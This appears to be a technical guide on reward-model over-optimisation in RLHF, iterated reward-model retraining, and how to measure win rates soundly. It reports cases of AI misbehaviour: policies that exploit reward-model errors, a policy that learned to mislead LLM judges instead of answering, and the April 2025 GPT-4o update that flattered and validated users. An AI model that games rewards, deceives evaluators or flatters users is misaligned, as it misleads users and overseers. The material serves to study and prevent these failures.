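**Early stopping** needs a measure of quality other than the reward model, because the reward doesn't show when quality peaks. It also cannot improve on the best checkpoint in the run. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a summarisation policy whose gold score peaked at around 100 nats. Stopping exactly at that peak would still have produced a worse policy than the researchers' method did.

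**A KL penalty** worked much like early stopping for Gao and colleagues. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but the score at a given divergence was no higher than without a penalty. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. The penalty also doesn't account for how a change affects quality. It penalizes a policy for switching from British to American spelling, which leaves quality the same, while a small, targeted change can do a lot of harm and incur little penalty.

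The right strength is also hard to find. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation against a single reward model, and the policy then improved much less. Ono and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 was too weak to prevent a collapse, with or without their own method.

**Ensembles** combine several reward models so that the policy cannot exploit one model's mistake. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

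Suppose five reward models all give one response 2.0, while another response gets 1.5 from four of them and 6.0 from the fifth. The second response has the higher average, 2.4 to 2.0. The first ranks higher if we use the lowest score instead, 2.0 to 1.5, or if we subtract half the variance from the average, 2.0 to 0.78.

In best-of-n tests, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance between its scores did not lead to over-optimisation, even when 25% of the training labels were deliberately flipped. Averaging the scores led to over-optimisation when labels were flipped. All three methods outperformed a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Under PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. The ensemble helped even when each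 reward model was about as large as the policy.

Ono and colleagues got much less encouraging results in 2026. The table gives win rates against reference responses, judged by a gold model. The ordinary training column shows results for Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The ensemble used the variance penalty.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
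|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than they started, and the ensemble prevented most or all of that damage. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than ordinary training every time. This may be because Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, whereas Coste and colleagues used five full-sized ones. But larger reward models did not fix this for the smallest policy. Four of the six ensemble results also come from a single run.

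A more basic limit of ensembles is that the variance penalty misses biases that all the models share. If all five reward models overrate long answers by the same amount, the penalty is zero. Models trained on the same pairs from the same starting point are likely to share such biases.

**Discounting fragile scores** is the idea behind SignCert-PO, the method that Ono and colleagues propose. The most damaging errors are those that give a rollout's advantage the wrong sign. For each rollout, the method calculates how far the weights of the reward model's scalar head would have to move to flip that sign:

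Δ = |advantage| / distance

The distance is between the reward model's internal vector for the rollout and the average vector for its group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the training is.

Suppose two rollouts each have an advantage of 0.6, but one is at a distance of 3 from its group's average and the other is at a distance of 12. Their values of Δ are 0.2 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the closer rollout keeps half its advantage, while the farther one gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score.

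The calculation adds almost no time to training and needs neither extra reward models nor the preference data. In the run that Ono and colleagues analysed most closely, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses stayed around 60%, whereas under ordinary training it fell towards 50%, the level of guessing. The benefit was largest when the reward model had little training data. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a method that changes how the reward model is trained did better than SignCert-PO, reaching 78.3%. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its win rate with the gold model, and a developer working with real human preferences would not have such a model.

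**Bounded or reshaped rewards** limit the influence of extreme scores, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. But a function such as tanh keeps responses in the same order, so best-of-n sampling still picks the same one. In reinforcement learning, such a function shrinks the advantage of an absurd response that scores highest, but training still favours that response.

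Bounding the reward can also discard real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that no longer distinguishes a large loss from a ruinous one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining reshaped rewards with limits on how far the policy can move, because neither is enough alone.

**Larger reward models** reduce the errors themselves. When Gao and colleagues increased the reward model's size, β fell smoothly and α barely changed under reinforcement learning, so quality peaked later and higher. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would raise peak quality under reinforcement learning from 3.1 to 5.0. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its training data raised it by about 1.1. In tests by Coste and colleagues,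 larger reward models and ensembles helped more together than either did alone.

Some of these gold-model experiments included random label errors (Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels), but none tested mistakes that labellers share. Gao and colleagues name the gap between the labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their study. In a real project, a larger reward model may learn these shared mistakes more accurately. A fixed reward model also learns nothing from the new kinds of response that the policy produces. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model helps, though Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, still found a little over-optimisation after four rounds.

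## Retraining the reward model as the language model changes

Developers can repeat the pipeline in rounds so that the reward model keeps learning from new kinds of response. In each round, labellers compare responses from the latest policy, and developers train a new reward model on a mixture of old and new comparisons. Reinforcement learning against this reward model then produces the policy for the next round.

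In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model almost continuously, 19 times during a single reinforcement learning run, each time with a new scalar head and one pass over all the labels so far. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy whose reward model was trained on 60,000 labels of the original model's responses, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news articles. But a bug in any component broke the whole run, and by the time the team identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. They recommended collecting labels in separate batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

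### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In late 2024 they trained four reward models, each on all the pairs collected up to that point, and tested each on four batches of pairs. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on pairs where annotators judged responses to existing conversations.

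| Newest training batch | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model did only a little better than guessing on batches newer than its training data. On pairs from live chats with annotators, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%. Retraining restored accuracy on each new batch with almost no loss on the old ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the labelling guidelines nearly constant. The product and its users' conversations also changed over those months, so the policy's new responses may not explain the whole drop.

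### Keeping the tests useful

The table also shows why each round needs new test pairs. In December, a developer who still tested the September model on September pairs would have seen a reassuring 72.5%. Test prompts must stay out of training in every later round, even though the responses to them change. Meta regularly refreshes its evaluation prompts from recent traffic and keeps them separate from all training prompts.

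Ziegler and colleagues had labellers compare the current policy's outputs with the original model's to measure progress, then added those comparisons to the reward model's training data. Reusing the comparisons saves money, but they can no longer serve as test data for later reward models.

A developer who can afford several labels for only some pairs should probably collect them for the test pairs. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. When they tested on one randomly chosen label per pair, training seemed to help very little, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same reward model improved from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training only on unanimous pairs gave no better results than training on single labels.

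The reinforcement learning prompts can also go out of date. In a chat, the prompt includes the model's own earlier replies, so it changes when the model does. Meta trained the same checkpoint separately on prompts from the latest model's traffic and on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a test with users, training on the newer prompts raised depth of engagement among active users by 10.6% and breadth of engagement across all users by 1.6%, compared with training on the older ones.

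### Which pairs to keep and where to restart

Wolf and colleagues compared the main options in a simulation in 2025, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

1. The policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, and the gold model labelled them.
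2. A new reward model trained on the chosen pairs for five epochs.
3. The policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps on separate prompts, with a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0001).
4. The gold model scored checkpoints from every 300 steps on 2,000 prompts that the researchers never used for training.

Nearly every configuration was repeated with eight random seeds. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU, plus 18 hours for the gold model's scoring.

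| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Pool all rounds, use only the newest, or sample equally from all rounds | Pooling did best, and sampling slightly beat using only the newest |
| Reward model | Use the newest, average all the models' scores, take their lowest score, or average their weights | With small reward models, averaging scores or weights gave little benefit; with larger ones, averaging scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling the data |
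| Starting policy | Return to the SFT model, continue from the last policy, or start partway between the last round's first and final policies | Returning to the SFT model was the most reliable |

After one round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. After four rounds, they stayed positive at that distance with all three ways of choosing pairs. Pooling's advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

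Some of that advantage must come from quantity, because by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the other two. Comparing sampling with using only the newest pairs is a fairer test of whether old pairs are useful, since those datasets were the same size, and their results differed only slightly. Old pairs therefore seem worth keeping mainly because they are extra data that the developer has already paid for. Ensuring that each prompt appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference.

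Combining reward models makes use of earlier rounds without retraining on all their data. Averaging the models' scores requires running every old reward model on every rollout, while averaging their weights produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. At the smaller size, neither method clearly beat the newest reward model alone.

The choice of starting policy led to the most serious failures. When training continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Its responses had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer distinct responses to compare. Starting partway between two policies led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Returning to the SFT model discards the previous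 policy's training, but the new reward model still benefits from the pairs that policy produced. Meta also starts from Llama 3.1 and carries much of its progress forward as data, including high-scoring responses from earlier models.

Most methods improved little after the third round. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of reward-model scores with the gold model's, and found a mismatch that the average scores did not show and that grew again at high KL divergence in every round. Like other gold-model experiments, this one did not test mistakes that human labellers share, which would probably recur in every round.

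Optimising hard within a round is risky even with fresh labels. For Meta's twelfth version, the reward model scored the new responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a seven-day test with users, the breadth of engagement barely changed and the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning sign. That limit is based largely on one failure, so other developers would need to find their own limits.

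### Reweighting old pairs

New labels are slow and expensive to collect. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

w = [ π(y_w|x) × π(y_l|x) ] / [ π_SFT(y_w|x) × π_SFT(y_l|x) ]

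where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the other, the pair counts 1.5 times. A reward model that is too small to fit human preferences everywhere will then fit them best on the responses that the policy now tends to give.

In one experiment, researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 rollouts, restarted the value model, and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. After three such stages, a 1-billion-parameter summarisation policy had a 73.6% win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The gains on general instructions were smaller, such as from 66.1% to 69.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

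The weights may have contributed little. The raw ratios vary so much that a few pairs would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely then gets at most 1.4% more weight than one whose probability has not changed. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

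Some of the remaining gain could come simply from training a new reward model, whose errors differ from those the policy has been exploiting. A reward model retrained with equal weights would test this explanation, but the main comparisons don't include one. Weakening PPO's usual KL penalty alone did not match the full method.

The method also requires the SFT model's probability for every response in the data, which rules out most downloaded preference datasets. Changing the weights on the pairs cannot add information about kinds of response that nobody has labelled.

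### Using the policy's internal states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, passes the vectors from the policy's last layer to the reward model. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own final vector before the scalar head computes the score. Only the module and the head continue to train, so each update takes little compute.

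R2M needs no new human labels. In each group of rollouts, it treats the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains on that pair. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores so that rewards within the group don't become nearly identical.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, for a policy based on Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Win rate |
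|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% |
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| RLOO, adding the policy's vectors without further reward-model training | 24.4% |
| RLOO, retraining only the scalar head on self-labelled pairs | 31.0% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% |

The policy's vectors therefore helped only after the reward model had learned to use them. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

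Self-labelling risks reinforcing the reward model's own errors, such as a bias towards long answers. That bias did not seem to grow here, since R2M's responses were about 8% shorter than those from ordinary RLOO. But the method still has no outside labels to correct errors that the reward model makes confidently.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) gets new training pairs by comparing the updated policy's responses with the previous policy's. Mixing these with pairs labelled by the original reward model produced a better policy than using either kind alone.

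### Sharing one network

R2M keeps the policy and the reward model as separate networks. Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine them in one network with separate outputs for tokens and scores. They hoped the reward model would improve with the policy and so become harder to exploit, and sharing would also have saved compute. Several attempts failed because the data were unbalanced, with at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. Keeping the network good at both tasks would have taken many passes over the labels, which leads to overfitting.

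Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, got a shared model to work by turning judging into another writing task. The model reads several responses and writes a score for each, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the correct one:

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

When the model judges three responses, putting two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order earns a reward of 0.33. GRPO can therefore train the model to judge in the same way as it trains the model to answer. The best training mixture had equal parts of preference data, reasoning problems with checkable answers, and open-ended instructions, for which the model scored its own responses. The open-ended instructions were added only after 100 steps, once the model had practised judging.

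On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the AlpacaEval score to 44.84, compared with 42.24 for training against a separate generative reward model. The paper also reports that URPO beat that reward model on RewardBench, 85.15 to 83.55, but that result used a different mixture, which left out open-ended instructions and scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. Without preference data, the RewardBench score was 62.39, so the model still needed outside labels to become a good judge. The method also depends on the starting model, since reinforcement learning collapsed on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and worked only on a version with extra training in reasoning.

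*Cooper* (2025) keeps the language model and reward model as separate networks but updates both in every training step. Its reward model takes a reference answer as input along with each rollout, so the method suits prompts that have one.

### How goblins spread between models

Repeated training can also pass an error on to later models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and other creatures often in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed at first, but the habit was much more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

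The mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training rollouts that contained creature words with others for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the rollouts with creature words higher. The post does not say whether this reward came from a trained reward model.

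That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions rose during training with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit could also spread because developers reused model outputs as SFT data. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. OpenAI does not estimate how much each route contributed.

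OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes a stopgap instruction that told the coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

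Returning to the SFT model each round would not have removed this habit, because the SFT data contained it. Developers also have to check the data that pass from one round to the next. Nie and colleagues count features such as emojis and stock phrases in preferred and rejected responses, in the outputs they select for SFT, and in the model's responses after each stage of training. If a feature is much more common among the preferred or selected responses, they can correct the data before the next model learns it. This works only for features someone has thought to count. OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked to add them to the list.

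## Measuring the result on the target task

After reinforcement learning, a developer usually has several numbers that suggest the policy has improved. These numbers measure different things, but papers may present any of them as the result.

### Four measurements

| Measurement | What a rise shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on training prompts | The policy is learning to score higher | Memorised prompts, and every error of the reward model |
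| Same reward model on new prompts | The higher scores carry over to new prompts | Every error of the reward model |
| Different scorer on new prompts | The gain does not depend on one reward model's quirks | Errors that both scorers share |
| Human judgement on new prompts | People prefer the new responses | Faults that the judges cannot see or have no instructions to look for |

Suppose the average reward rises by 2.0 points on the training prompts and by 1.9 on new ones, but an independent judge prefers the policy's responses to the starting model's only half the time. The two reward gains are close, so the policy has not just memorised its training prompts. The 50% win rate suggests that it has learned to exploit the reward model, which a developer who measured only reward would mistake for success.

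The training reward is mainly useful for debugging, because a reward that never rises means something is broken. Amazon monitored Rufus-Air by using the same reward model to score responses to new prompts. This checks for memorised prompts but repeats all of the reward model's mistakes.

A different scorer catches many of those mistakes, though not all. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large open model to label the data for smaller judges, then trained policies against those judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the policies eventually got nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from the large model fell.

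When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores rose too, but when Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of answering the question. The policy also did very well on Arena-Hard v2, which had a different judge, different prompts and pairwise comparisons instead of scores. Reading a sample of responses takes an hour or two and is worth doing even when the scores are high.

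### How OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT

The human evaluation of InstructGPT in 2022 is still a good example because it kept both the prompts and some of the judges separate from training. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not in the training sets. Some of the judges had labelled training data, but Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of it. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the policy had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. The new judges came from the same vendors, though, so they were probably similar to the first group.

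Labellers rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained made-up facts. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers cared about most. The evaluation therefore tested more than how well the policy had learned the reward model's priorities.

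The researchers also worried that their test prompts were unfair to GPT-3. Customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT, so they were mostly direct instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. The researchers ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar.

The evaluation had weaknesses that are common in this kind of work. Most comparisons had only one labeller each, to save money. The labellers had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted. There were only about 40 labellers, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

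### Designing a win rate

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. It depends on several choices unrelated to the policy.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, so a modest effort to improve the baseline removed 14 points of the apparent gain.

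The starting model is the right baseline for measuring what reinforcement learning added, while a competitor's model is better for deciding which of the two models to use. A very weak baseline makes differences between good policies hard to see. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement that raises a win rate from 50% to 55% against one baseline would raise a 95% win rate against a weaker baseline to only 95.9%. Ouyang and colleagues chose their largest SFT model as the common baseline because it performed near the middle of the group.

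Comparing two models directly is still more reliable than inferring the result from their win rates against a common baseline. InstructGPT beat that SFT model 73.4% of the time, and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on Flan beat it 29.8% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the Flan model about 87% of the time. When labellers compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78% of the time.

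LLM judges often favour whichever response comes first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare each pair of responses from those families in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

Random inconsistency cannot explain a rate that high. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts disagree with probability

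2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. The Gemma judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, about what one would expect from a judge that ignored the content and picked the first response 88% of the time. Newer judges may be steadier, but a developer can easily check.

The usual solution is to judge each pair in both orders and count half a win if the verdict reverses when the order is swapped. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also pulls the win rate towards 50%. If half the verdicts reverse and the policy wins 70% of the rest, its win rate is 60%. Reports should therefore give the reversal rate alongside the win rate.

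The win rate depends on how ties are counted. If a policy wins 150 comparisons, loses 100 and ties 250, its win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win and 60% when ties are left out. Either rule is reasonable if the developer states it, but win rates from papers that use different rules are not comparable. Forcing judges to choose a winner turns many ties into random choices, which makes the estimate noisier. InstructGPT's labellers could rank responses as equal, and their instructions encouraged this when the quality was similar.

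Judges tend to favour longer responses, so a policy can raise its win rate just by writing more. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this with a statistical model that estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. A simpler check is to compute the win rate separately for pairs of similar length. Both methods can remove a real gain when the extra length is useful, for instance when the baseline left out half the answer. It is best to report the raw win rate, the adjusted one and the average lengths.

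### Judges that favour their own family

Evaluators must also choose a judge and check it for favouritism. A judge may prefer its own family's responses because they are better, so that preference alone doesn't show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgements of quality, while Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's responses.

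Each of the four judges favoured its own family's responses more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's responses 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Controlling for human judgements of the same responses did not shrink the effect. The obvious test instead made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's responses were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

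Judges may favor their own family's text partly because it is more familiar. On average, they assigned each token of that text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families, and accounting for this difference reduced the estimated bias by 61%. The researchers caution that this does not prove familiarity causes the bias, because good text might also be more predictable to a judge.

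An advantage of 6.7 points is large by the standards of public leaderboards. The typical gap between adjacent entries in AlpacaEval 2's top ten was 1.09 points in May 2026, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Other studies find a less uniform pattern:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses after controlling for quality. Older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B was harder on its own responses.
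- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found modest leniency towards their own families across 7,489 decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The bias is common enough that developers should check for it, but its size and even its direction depend on the judge.

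Comparing the policy with its own starting model should cancel much of this bias, because both responses come from the same family, but it does not cancel a bias that the policy picked up during training.

### When the judge also shaped the training data

If GPT-4o labels the preference pairs used to train a reward model, and then judges the policy trained against that reward model, a high win rate partly shows that the policy has learned GPT-4o's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of connection matters.

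In one experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral 7B was trained on each set. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged these two students against each other. A student's leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50. The final figure averages the scores for both students.

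| Connection between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

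The last row is closest to a reward-model pipeline, because the judge supplied only preferences and the student wrote the responses. At win rates near 50%, a score of 5.2% means the student's win rate is about five points higher under the judge that supplied the labels than under the other judge, enough to make a true 50% look like 55%. The study didn't include reward-model training or reinforcement learning, so the effect in a full pipeline could be larger or smaller.

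The leakage also varied between pairs of judges and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was generally higher on subjective questions than on mathematics, which is unfortunate because developers most need a learned reward and an LLM judge for subjective tasks.

Asking the judge to be fair is unlikely to help. Li and colleagues tested remedies against human labels and found that a prompt warning the judge about the bias left their error measure almost unchanged (18.3, compared with 17.8 without the warning). Adjusting the judge's verdicts using a separate calibration set reduced the error to 7.3.

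The best precaution is a judge unrelated to the source of the preference labels, the reward model and the model that wrote the SFT data. This can be difficult with public datasets, which often mix responses and labels from many models. In that case, a developer can use judges from two or three companies and report each result separately. If scores improve only with the related judge, the improvement is doubtful.

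It also helps to check the judge against human ratings of the policy's own responses. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used LLM judges for both the reward and the evaluation, so its three authors rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The average correlation between the judge's rankings and the human rankings was 0.831, about the same as the 0.822 between the human raters. But the judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers relied on its scores to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harm.

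### How precise a win rate is

A win rate is an estimate from a sample of prompts. If the measured rate is p and there are n independent prompts, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

A win rate of 55% on 500 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 59.4%. The policy is probably better than the baseline, but the improvement could be trivial or substantial.

A test of this size will also miss many real gains. If a policy's true win rate is 55%, the confidence interval from 500 prompts lies entirely above 50% only about 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 780 prompts, and shrinking the margin of error to 2 percentage points takes about 2,400.

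The formula treats every comparison as a win or a loss. Counting ties as half a win narrows the interval, so in the earlier example with 250 ties the margin would be 3.1 points instead of 4.4. The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Judging 500 pairs in both orders produces 1,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each pair aren't independent, so using n = 1,000 could make the interval up to 30% too narrow. Including several prompts from one customer causes a similar problem.

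### Why one training run is not enough

The interval above reflects only the variation from the choice of prompts, which is enough for deciding whether to release one particular policy. To claim that a reward model or a training method works, a developer also needs to know how much results vary between runs with different random seeds.

For example, suppose three runs of the same recipe have win rates of 58%, 55% and 49%. A developer who trained only the first policy would report 58%. The average is 54%, but with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the recipe's average win rate is about 43% to 65%. More test prompts would hardly narrow it.

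Rane and colleagues trained three policies with PPO-OR and three with ordinary PPO, and PPO-OR's average reward was higher by 0.305. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.158 for PPO-OR and 0.110 for PPO, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.02 to 0.63, so even a lead that size could be due to chance. When they made the same change to GRPO, the average reward was slightly lower, 0.457 compared with 0.488.

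### Choosing a checkpoint and testing it once

Picking the checkpoint with the best test-set score inflates the result, and more candidates inflate it further. In the earlier example, the best of 20 checkpoints appeared to win 54% of the time, although none was better than the starting model. With 100 such checkpoints, 20 from each of five seeds, the highest win rate on 500 prompts will average about 55.6%. The usual interval around that figure, 51.2% to 60.0%, excludes 50%, so a developer could report a significant improvement when there was none. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

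A sound order avoids the problem:

1. Before training, choose the baseline, the judge, the rule for ties and the main measure.
2. Train with several seeds and save checkpoints from each run.
3. Compare the checkpoints on validation prompts, using a scorer other than the reward model, and pick one from each run by the same rule.
4. Test those checkpoints once on the final test prompts, and report every seed.
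5. Have people compare a sample of the responses.

If the developer changes the training because of a disappointing result, they need new test prompts for the next version, because the old ones influenced that change.

Ouyang and colleagues chose their SFT models by reward-model score on validation prompts. This score predicted human preferences better than the SFT loss did, and using it was reasonable because those models had never trained against the reward model. It would be a poor way to choose among checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run, since the highest-scoring checkpoint may be the one that exploits the reward model most.

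### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that the update had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in more detail.

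The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them.

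OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, were generally positive, and so was an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

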